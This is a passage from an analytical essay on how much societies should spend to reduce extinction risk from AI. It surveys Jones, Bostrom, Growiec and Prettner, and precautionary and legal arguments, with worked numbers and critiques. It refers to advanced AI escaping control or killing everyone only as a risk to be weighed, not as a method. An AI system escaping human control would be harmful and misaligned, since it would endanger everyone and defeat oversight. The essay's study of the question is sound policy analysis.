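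The 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. At most $10 billion of the cost is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for biosecurity, so the result for the package doesn't show whether the AI part is worth funding. On the same assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000.

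### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base their policy on the longtermist argument, because acting on it would require too much sacrifice from citizens. A government that did so might pay scientists large salaries to stay out of slightly dangerous fields, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. To fund such projects, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care, and voters would remove it from office. Under cost-benefit analysis, citizens pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them, and US agencies already have to use this method for major regulations.

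They also argue that a government would give up little safety by adopting only the measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. The best measures against extinction pass it, and further measures add less because they overlap with those. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10% chance that, if it does, it causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point.

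The main exception is refuges, which would save few people now alive but might let survivors rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges with the amount citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If each American were willing to pay $5, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

A longtermist could reply that even a small difference in risk matters enormously when Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake. The argument from democracy concerns what an elected government can sustain, so it does not apply to a private foundation.

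### A 1% risk and a year's income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on reducing the danger from AI alone. Growiec and Prettner have modelled the separate question of whether advanced AI's benefits justify the risk.

If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States' annual gross domestic product (GDP) per person of about $85,000. People would be paying to protect the rest of their lives, perhaps 40 years or more, and could spread the cost over time. If the danger lies within the next two decades, Jones suggests that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending reduces the risk.

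To allow for that, Jones derives a condition for the best share of income to spend, *s*:

s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity of risk to spending × risk × value of life

The condition holds when another dollar spent on safety does exactly as much good as another dollar of consumption. Jones puts the risk at 1%. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption at $56,000 a year. Jones finds it plausible that the elasticity is at least 0.01, meaning that spending 1% more would reduce the risk by at least 0.01% of its size, for example from 1% to 0.9999%. Using 0.01 gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so *s* is just under 1.8%.

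Jones's full model lets the elasticity change as spending rises. The baseline assumes a one-time risk that occurs after ten years and is 1% if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. It sets relative risk aversion (θ), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption grows, to 2, so each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

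| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger strikes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

The best share to spend is zero when even the first dollar does less good than the consumption it replaces. In Jones's model, this happens if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the risk is still 1% but spending is only a fifth as effective. Zero is most likely to be best when the risk is low and spending is ineffective.

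Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Jones repeats these results in slides from August 2025, and the abstract of the published chapter keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios. The results for the 0% to 2% range depend on treating every risk in it as equally likely, so only one run in 20 starts from a risk below 0.1%. Someone who thought 0.01% as plausible as 1% would find that the best share is zero in many more cases.

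### Ten years of spending counted as one

The large shares in the table are hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million per life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At that value, the reduction is worth about $33,000, a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 paper. The model measures income in ten-year units but the value of life in single years of consumption, so a decade of lost income counts as one year's loss. With both in ten-year units, the best share of GDP to spend is zero in the baseline. It becomes positive only if the initial risk is above about 2.4% or the spending works much better than Jones assumes. At a risk of 5%, a typical answer in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best share is about 8% of GDP a year. The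 same correction would lower the averages from the random runs.

The simpler formula also gives a smaller result, 1.8% of one year's income, or about 0.18% a year over a decade. For the United States that is roughly $56 billion a year, still a large sum. The formula's fixed elasticity makes the first few billion dollars very effective, so its recommended spending is above zero in cases where the corrected model's is zero.

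### What the money would buy

The result therefore depends heavily on how much safety a dollar buys, and nobody has measured that. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed work would remove 1% of the risk. In Jones's baseline, $100 billion removes about 0.1% of it. If the risk is 1%, spending $1 billion under Greaves and MacAskill's assumption yields a benefit worth about $330 billion to Americans alone, while spending $100 billion under Jones's yields about $37 billion. Both calculations use the same risk and the same value of life, but the first programme is worth far more than it costs and the second is worth less.

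It is also unclear what the money would buy. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper at a conference, replies in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is worth too much. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. Society would then bear losses from delayed medicines and slower growth, in addition to spending on research. Jones's slides do mention slowing down and focusing on narrow systems for uses such as medical research.

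### Whether extinction is the sum of everyone's deaths

Jones supports the large figures with a comparison to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led the United States to give up nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid it. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that it is far from clear that 4% was the right amount. Lashkari adds that Covid caused identifiable deaths and that the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) points out that people who stayed at home protected mainly themselves, and that a government could give vaccines to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, so other countries can benefit without paying.

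Chevalier thinks asteroid defence is a closer parallel. By her rough estimate, the United States spent at most $3 billion to reduce the chance of a deadly impact on its population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That would save about 4,000 expected lives at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. Perhaps people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths. They may also find very small probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA. A low budget shows what a government has been willing to spend, which may be less than it should spend.

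The value of a statistical life is also estimated from risks far smaller than 1%. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a chance a hundred times as large. Jones's model partly allows for this, because giving up consumption hurts more as people get poorer. The forum essay *The value of a statistical life is not a good metric* objects that governments use the figure only in particular settings and apply it inconsistently. This weakens the claim that spending to prevent extinction merely follows existing practice, though governments could also fix the inconsistency by applying the figure more widely.

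### Current spending on AI safety

Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe at under $100 million a year. That figure is probably well out of date, since they support it with Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. In January 2026, Gilson reported Jones's view that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In slides, Jones describes spending a third of 1% of US GDP, about $100 billion a year, as easy to justify.

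Much safety research takes place inside AI companies, so the total is hard to establish. Gan's model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a laboratory devotes 5% of its computing power to safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

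Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1% of US GDP. Spending 5% of that on safety would take around $15 billion a year, over a hundred times Shulman and Thornley's figure but about a quarter of the $56 billion from Jones's corrected formula. Any such total depends on what counts as safety work, because, as Gan notes, some of it also makes AI more capable. Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that Congress and the president had kept up asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets while reducing spending on AI risk.

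### The other risks under the same rule

Cost-benefit analysis puts the same price on an expected death whatever causes it. At $10 million per life, programme A's 45,000 expected lives are worth $450 billion, programme B's 500,000 are worth $5 trillion, and programme C's 800,000 are worth $8 trillion. C is again worth 1.6 times as much as B. A government that followed the method strictly would fund every programme whose benefits exceeded its costs. If each cost $100 billion, it would fund all three, and preventing extinction would displace the others only if the budget were fixed.

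The order changes if a government counts only its own citizens, as Shulman and Thornley do in their main calculation. Programme C's cut of 0.01 percentage points saves about 33,000 American lives in expectation, worth $330 billion. If everyone programme A would save is American, A is worth $450 billion and comes first. A national government has reason to prioritise preventing dangers concentrated at home unless other countries share the cost of preventing extinction. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

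More common dangers also have better data. Shulman and Thornley note that pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and they cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. This calculation doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Using a similar value of life, Martin and Pindyck find that people would give up 10% or more of their annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, although the amount they would pay to remove one danger depends on which others remain.

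Many AI harms kill nobody, and the value of a statistical life does not measure them. Analysts can add the money lost to fraud directly, and at $10 million per life, a loss of $100 billion counts as much as 10,000 deaths. Wrongful accusations and fake intimate images are harder to price. So are the catastrophes on Lashkari's list that would leave people alive, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of political power. To include a permanent dictatorship, an analyst would have to estimate what people now alive would pay to avoid one. The freedom of later generations would then count only as much as people now alive cared about it.

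## Accepting some extinction risk for the benefits of AI

Safety measures that slow AI down also delay its benefits, which might include great wealth, cures for most diseases and much longer lives. Several economists and philosophers have calculated how much extinction risk these benefits could justify. Their answers range from almost none to more than 90%, depending mainly on whether AI would lengthen lives and on how much people gain from being richer.

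### Deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from disease and ageing. If a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could prevent these deaths, about 170,000 more people would die for every day it was delayed.

Programme C, which lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, averts 800,000 expected deaths among people now alive. If it also delayed such an AI by five days, 850,000 people who might have lived would die, so the programme would do people now alive more harm than good. By the same arithmetic, a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it cut the risk of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points.

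These figures hold only if AI would eventually prevent nearly all of today's deaths. If it prevented only half of them, half as many people would die because of a delay. Safety research that doesn't slow AI down causes no such deaths, so someone who accepts a risk of extinction can still want to spend heavily on reducing it.

### The surgery comparison

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which other writers have used, because a healthy person can stay safe by refusing to play, whereas the patient will soon die without surgery. Everyone now alive is in a similar position to the patient, because ageing will kill them within decades if nothing else kills them first.

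His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of failure is below the break-even level:

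break-even risk = 1 − expected years without AI ÷ expected years with it

With Bostrom's numbers, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. It depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If AI added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

Maximising average life expectancy gives strange results at these extremes. A procedure that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 42. That procedure is preferable under Bostrom's formula too, and he notes that the risk in his model can also represent the expected share of people who die.

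People may also value their first extra decades more than decades that come after a thousand years of life. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. In later models he therefore uses a curve from health economics on which each additional year adds slightly less value than the one before. In the simple model, this curve would lower the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%.

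### How long to wait

Developers can also launch later, after more safety work. In Bostrom's first timing model, the risk of a failed launch falls by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5% of people die in each year before the launch. Waiting is worthwhile until another year of safety work would save fewer expected lives than the year's ordinary deaths would cost. His formula gives these waiting times:

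| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if the risk is now 20% | Best wait if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

When safety research makes little progress, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, so the best choice is to launch at once, even at a 50% risk of extinction. When progress is very fast, a short wait removes most of the danger. The longest waits are best when progress is between these extremes.

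The model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Its annual death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom gets this rate by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but most people now alive are young and unlikely to die soon. If the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile when the risk is above about 19% using the model's death rate, or above about 6% using the actual rate.

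Bostrom also finds that caring less about the distant future usually favours a later launch, because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries, while a better quality of life after launch favours an earlier one. He then lets the speed of safety progress vary. He expects progress to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence and before they deploy it widely, since researchers could then study the system itself and use it in their work. After a year or so, progress would slow again.

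In many versions of this model, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions, speeding up the earlier stage is worthwhile because it lets the pause come sooner.

Better medicine could justify delaying superintelligence for much longer. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that ageing would soon kill 90% fewer of them even without superintelligence, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now.

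He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military programmes or less cautious countries, or become a permanent ban. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its head start, because it would end automatically when a competitor caught up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, which would leave little time for safety work.

### What the life-expectancy calculation leaves out

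Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It covers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. Including them would greatly change the result. If 10¹⁶ people are still to come, as in his 2013 paper, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 160 million would justify a year's delay that led to 62 million deaths.

People now alive may also care about what happens after their deaths. Bostrom thinks the wish to protect one's children and grandchildren, which favours caution, is roughly cancelled out by the wish to save one's parents and grandparents, which favours haste. Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that this still covers only people alive today and so leaves out his own concern for future generations. A wish for humanity to continue also favours caution, and no obvious opposing wish cancels it out.

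Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would make anything like the trade in Bostrom's models. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of everyone being killed in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1% and find the question absurd. This is a guess, and neither he nor Bostrom has survey evidence on the question. Bostrom's curve for the value of extra years comes from studies of individual health, in which the patient's choice doesn't affect whether everyone else survives.

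Häggström also fears that policymakers will take the paper as a guide, and that it will encourage Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to press ahead even faster. He thinks Bostrom can deflect criticism by saying that he only explored one point of view. Bostrom does state the paper's limits openly, so Häggström's complaint is more a warning against treating the arithmetic as advice than an objection to the arithmetic itself.

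The simple model also leaves out some options and outcomes. More limited AI systems might speed up medical research without the same danger. If they raised life expectancy to 200 years, the break-even risk for superintelligence would fall from 97% to 86%. A failed launch could leave people alive in permanent misery or under a permanent dictatorship. Anyone who considers either outcome worse than death should accept less risk than the formula allows.

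### Why great wealth may be worth little risk

Economists usually measure the benefits of AI by how much more people could consume. How much extinction risk those benefits justify depends on relative risk aversion (θ), which measures how quickly the utility of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

Jones showed how much depends on θ in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. He starts from the value of a year of life in the United States, about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If death has a utility of zero and *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, then:

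- for θ = 1, utility = 6 + ln *c*
- for θ = 2, utility = 7 − 1/*c*

Both formulas give a utility of 6 today. When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, about 0.69, so enough doublings can raise utility to any level. When θ is 2, the first doubling adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. These additions never total more than 1, so utility can never exceed 7. Utility has a ceiling for any θ above 1, because each doubling adds a fixed fraction of what the previous one added. At θ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5.

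If utility has a ceiling, there is a limit to the extinction risk worth taking, however rich AI makes people. At θ = 2, unlimited wealth would raise utility from 6 to 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the break-even risk is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. This is Bostrom's formula with utility in place of years. At θ = 1 there is no ceiling, and infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and says its lack of appeal is consistent with the large economic literature that takes θ to be above 1.

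In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Society should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because at that point a 1% chance of losing everything cancels out a 10% gain. At θ = 1, this happens only after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction has reached about one in three. At θ = 2, the value of life rises much faster as people get richer, so society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

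If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, AI should not run at all, even at θ = 1. At 2%, AI should stop once a year of life is worth five years of consumption, and it is already worth six. Doubling the yearly risk therefore cuts the total risk worth taking from one in three to zero.

Jones's first model also assumes that the economy grows only while AI is running. Houlden (2024), extending *The AI Dilemma*, allows consumption to grow by 2% a year without AI. People then give up less by switching AI off, and in one case the best length of time to run it falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk by 5% or 10% of its level. The pause is worthwhile only if the value of extra consumption declines slowly as people get richer, and either the future counts for a lot or the reduction is 10%. In the other cases, the delay to growth outweighs the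 added safety.

### Longer lives have no such ceiling

In his second model, Jones considers a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts AI. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. He compares an AI that only makes people richer with one that also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

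| θ | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At θ = 2, even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, while halving the death rate would raise it to 29%. Extra wealth adds less and less utility to each year of life, whereas an extra year adds a whole year's utility. Jones says longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mainly on medicine, and AI that made people rich without helping them live longer would justify much less risk. Jones chose the halved death rate as an illustration, not a forecast.

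Giving more weight to the future can make the acceptable risk even larger. When Jones discounts the future very little, an AI that brings infinite wealth and halves the death rate is worth an extinction risk of more than 90%. Without the lower death rate, the acceptable risk at θ = 2 is only 3.1%. The lower death rate matters so much because every later generation would also live longer, and the benefit adds up over a very long future.

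This appears to contradict the longtermist case for reducing extinction risk, but Jones's planner can only adopt AI now or never. Jones points out that waiting may be better if the risk can be lowered. A planner who cared about distant generations would have a strong reason to wait, since the same long future would still be available later.

### How close to zero the acceptable risk is

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find less extinction risk acceptable than Jones does. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and assume that it takes over the main decisions in the economy. In their model, consumption grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75% if the AI's goals match human interests, and everyone dies immediately if they don't.

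If the future is discounted at 3% a year, the largest risk worth taking is about 45% at θ = 1, 0.28% at θ = 1.5 and 0.001% at θ = 2. Growiec and Prettner regard θ = 1.5 as realistic. They conclude that a planner acting for humanity would probably avoid developing transformative AI unless it was almost completely safe.

At θ = 2 and with slower growth, Jones found an acceptable risk of 4.9%, thousands of times higher. Most of the difference comes from the value of life in each model. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At θ = 2, present utility is then 99.998% of its ceiling, so AI can barely raise it. A year of life is also worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six years in Jones's model. The last column of the table shows their calculation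 repeated with Jones's value.

| θ | Largest acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's model | The same if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

A higher θ still sharply lowers the risk worth taking. But the conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe depends on assuming a value of life far higher than any that governments use or researchers have measured.

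Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption a planner would give up to make AI safe if nobody could stop its development. They use θ = 1, because at higher values the planner would reject the AI or give up almost all consumption to make it safe. If there were a 1% chance that AI kills everyone immediately and, if it does not, a 1% chance that it does so after 50 years, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to remove both dangers.

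They present these probabilities as low estimates, in line with AI researcher Yann LeCun's views. However, the two 1% figures apply only if transformative AI arrives and takes over, which LeCun considers unlikely. He puts the overall risk below 0.01%.

The planner would also pay for safety out of the enormous incomes that AI creates. At 30% growth and 3% discounting, the planner would give up about 25% of consumption to remove a risk of nearly 2%, and would reach each standard of living about a year later. That is a modest price, and much easier to bear than a 25% cut in today's incomes. The 25% figure assumes that the spending removes the risk completely. As in Jones's later work on safety spending, the right budget depends on how much money can lower the risk.

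### Whether θ can govern choices about extinction

Economists estimate θ from ordinary decisions, such as how much people save or work when their circumstances change. These decisions involve fairly small changes in consumption, for which different values of θ give similar results. In Jones's formulas, doubling consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.7 at θ = 1 and to 6.5 at θ = 2. A thousandfold increase raises it to 12.9 at θ = 1 but to just under 7 at θ = 2. The disagreement about AI is over these very large increases, and nobody has observed people making choices at such levels of wealth.

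In these models, θ describes both how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time and how much risk they will accept. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that a person's attitude to saving may reveal little about humanity's willingness to risk extinction, and they call this "uncharted territory". For example, a cautious saver might still welcome some risk of extinction in exchange for the benefits of AI.

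The models also treat extinction as the sum of many individual deaths. To Jones's planner, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, which could justify accepting less risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this feeling evolved because a person who dies may leave children and relatives behind, while nobody survives an extinction. If people do regard extinction as worse, the acceptable risk is lower than the models imply at every value of θ.

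### Who takes the gamble

Even a perfect measure of the public's θ would matter little if other people made the decision. In a 2024 article for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide, and think these leaders' careers suggest an unusually low aversion to risk. Competition could also push the leaders to go ahead when they would rather wait.

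Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned risks of about 10% to 25% in interviews. On either set of figures in the table above, someone with a θ of 1 would accept any risk in that range for 30% growth, while someone with a θ of 2 would refuse even a 10% risk. A company head and a member of the public who agree about the danger could therefore still disagree about whether to launch if their values of θ differ.

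The public would also be divided. Jones expects poorer people to accept more risk, because extra income is worth more to them. Bostrom adds that old and sick people have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst-off strengthens the case for moving quickly. This assumes the benefits would reach them. If new treatments went mainly to the rich, poor people would bear the same risk of extinction for a much smaller gain.

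Nobody could opt out of a failed launch the way a heart patient can refuse an operation. Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A decision to wait would also bind people who had not agreed to it, including some who would die of diseases that AI might have cured. Under Häggström's standard, they could argue for an earlier launch, but they would have to persuade most of the other people whose lives were at stake.

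## Precaution when the probability is unknown

All the calculations so far need at least a rough probability of extinction. Advocates of precaution argue that society should guard strongly against extinction from AI even if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. They appeal to the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental law for dangers that scientists suspect but cannot yet prove.

### Weak and strong precaution

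The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a serious danger does not justify inaction. The best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, where governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. During climate negotiations the year before, Vanuatu's ambassador had said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why small island states could not wait for conclusive evidence.

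The strong form of the principle requires anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe. The United Nations General Assembly took this position in its World Charter for Nature (1982), under which activities "should not proceed" if nobody fully understands their possible harms. Weak precaution about AI might mean outside testing and more safety research while development continues. Strong precaution would mean keeping a powerful new system off the market until its developer had shown that it could not escape control. Nobody yet knows how to show that, so the result would be a ban of unknown length.

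The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects precaution as a general rule, but in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he proposed a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". Under this principle, when people face a potential catastrophe to which they cannot assign probabilities, regulators should keep a large margin of safety and achieve it as cheaply as they can. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that this is less demanding than cost-benefit analysis, because regulators must find the cheapest effective measure but need not show that its benefits exceed its costs.

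The title of *Big bang, low bar* (2023) is a slogan for the idea that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. Taking a risk seriously may only mean studying it. According to *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, urgent investigation and investment in precautions are warranted if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that they cannot be confident humanity would survive. That 1% is the chance of building such a technology, so the chance of extinction could be much lower.

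### Bengio's argument

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that precaution is necessary because the consequences of losing control of advanced AI would be extremely severe and the likelihood is very hard to establish. They note that scientists have applied the precautionary principle to research that makes pathogens more dangerous and to proposals for artificially cooling the climate. For AI, they take the principle to mean evaluating risks before taking them and avoiding experiments that could end in catastrophe.

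In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that with so much at stake, people who see no danger bear the burden of proof and need very strong evidence. Companies are racing to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and nobody knows how to make sure it will behave as its developers intend. He finds that many of the reassurances he hears are intuitions without convincing reasoning behind them.

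Bengio denies that this is a form of Pascal's wager. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction at 5%, which is not a tiny probability. Bengio regards such estimates as an important signal but would not base policy on them alone.

Calling the likelihood unknown is consistent with citing a survey of it, because the argument needs only a minimum probability. Someone can be confident that the risk is above 0.1% without knowing whether it is 1% or 10%. If the evidence could not support even a minimum, Bengio could not distinguish AI-caused extinction from any other disaster that nobody can rule out.

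Bengio also thinks that quickly doubling life expectancy would not be worth the risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom. Whether it would be depends on the size of the risk. In Jones's model, a person with a θ of 2 would accept up to a 29% chance of extinction in return for faster growth and a doubled life expectancy. Bengio's stronger argument is that society can have both safety and most of the benefits if it accepts curing cancer a little later. His team proposes "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own, and could speed up medical research with less danger. He acknowledges that competing companies and countries are not coordinating well enough to avoid dangerous experiments.

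### A duty under international law

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They point out that the precautionary principle appears in treaties on the climate, the oceans, chemicals and biotechnology, and conclude that it now applies to dangerous technologies in general. Other lawyers dispute this. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law.

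Lawyers also disagree about whether the principle requires governments to act or only allows them to. The WTO's appeal judges have let governments base health measures on the views of a respected minority of scientists, so a country that restricted AI could cite precaution in its defence if others complained. Druzin and colleagues argue for a duty to act, relying partly on a 2011 opinion in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They would also like AI developers to be required to prove that their products are safe, since developers have most of the relevant information, but they concede that this version of the principle lacks enough international support.

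Druzin and colleagues then turn to the right to life. It binds governments rather than companies, but it also requires governments to protect people from what companies do. In a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. A disputed future danger would fail that test. In 2019, however, the United Nations Human Rights Committee extended the duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and endorsed precaution against environmental ones. It later considered threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. They conclude that governments must also regulate AI that might kill everyone, for example by licensing and supervising it.

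The analogy is weakest on foreseeability. Courts have applied the duty to reservoirs and waste sites, where engineers know how failures happen and have records of past ones. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction at all. Courts also give governments wide discretion over how to protect life. Even a court that accepted the argument would probably require governments to do something without specifying how much.

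### Three rules for choosing without a probability

Decision theorists have developed more exact rules for people who feel unable to form credible probabilities, as Dominitz and Manski (2026) describe them in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. Suppose the agency choosing between programmes A, B and C knows only that the chance of extinction is between 0.1% and 10%. C still removes one-hundredth of the risk, and the figures for A and B stay the same.

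Under maximin, the agency compares each option's worst possible outcome and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin uses no probabilities, so the range makes no difference. The worst outcome is extinction whichever programme the agency funds, because C reduces the risk only slightly, so the three programmes tie. The agency could break the tie by comparing the next-worst cases, which would favour C, the only programme that could prevent extinction. But that comparison would favour C just as strongly if C had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of working.

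Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, recommends maximin for AI. The paper also describes a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models as a small step in the right direction. But extinction would still have been possible under that bill, so strict maximin gives no reason to prefer it to doing nothing. A decision maker has to give probability some weight to justify a measure that lowers a risk without removing it.

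Maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, does this. The agency calculates each option's expected outcome at every probability in the range, then judges the option by the worst of these. Whichever programme it funds, expected deaths are highest if the chance of extinction is 10%, so it plans as if the chance were 10%. C then averts 8 million expected deaths, 16 times as many as B.

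The same rule selects B instead if the agency counts only the deaths its own money averts, rather than all the deaths that remain. The least favourable figure for C is then 0.1%, at which C averts 80,000 expected deaths.

Under minimax regret, the agency compares each option with the best one it could have chosen. If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, B is best, and funding C would avert 420,000 fewer expected deaths. If the chance is 10%, C is best, and funding B would avert 7.5 million fewer. The agency chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

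| Programme | Expected deaths averted if the risk is 0.1% | Expected deaths averted if the risk is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45,000 | 45,000 | 7,955,000 |
| B | 500,000 | 500,000 | 7,500,000 |
| C | 80,000 | 8 million | 420,000 |

C is the best option by a wide margin. If the agency could split its budget, and results were proportional to spending, it would give about 95% of the money to C and 5% to B under minimax regret. Under maxmin expected utility, applied to all the remaining deaths, it would give everything to C.

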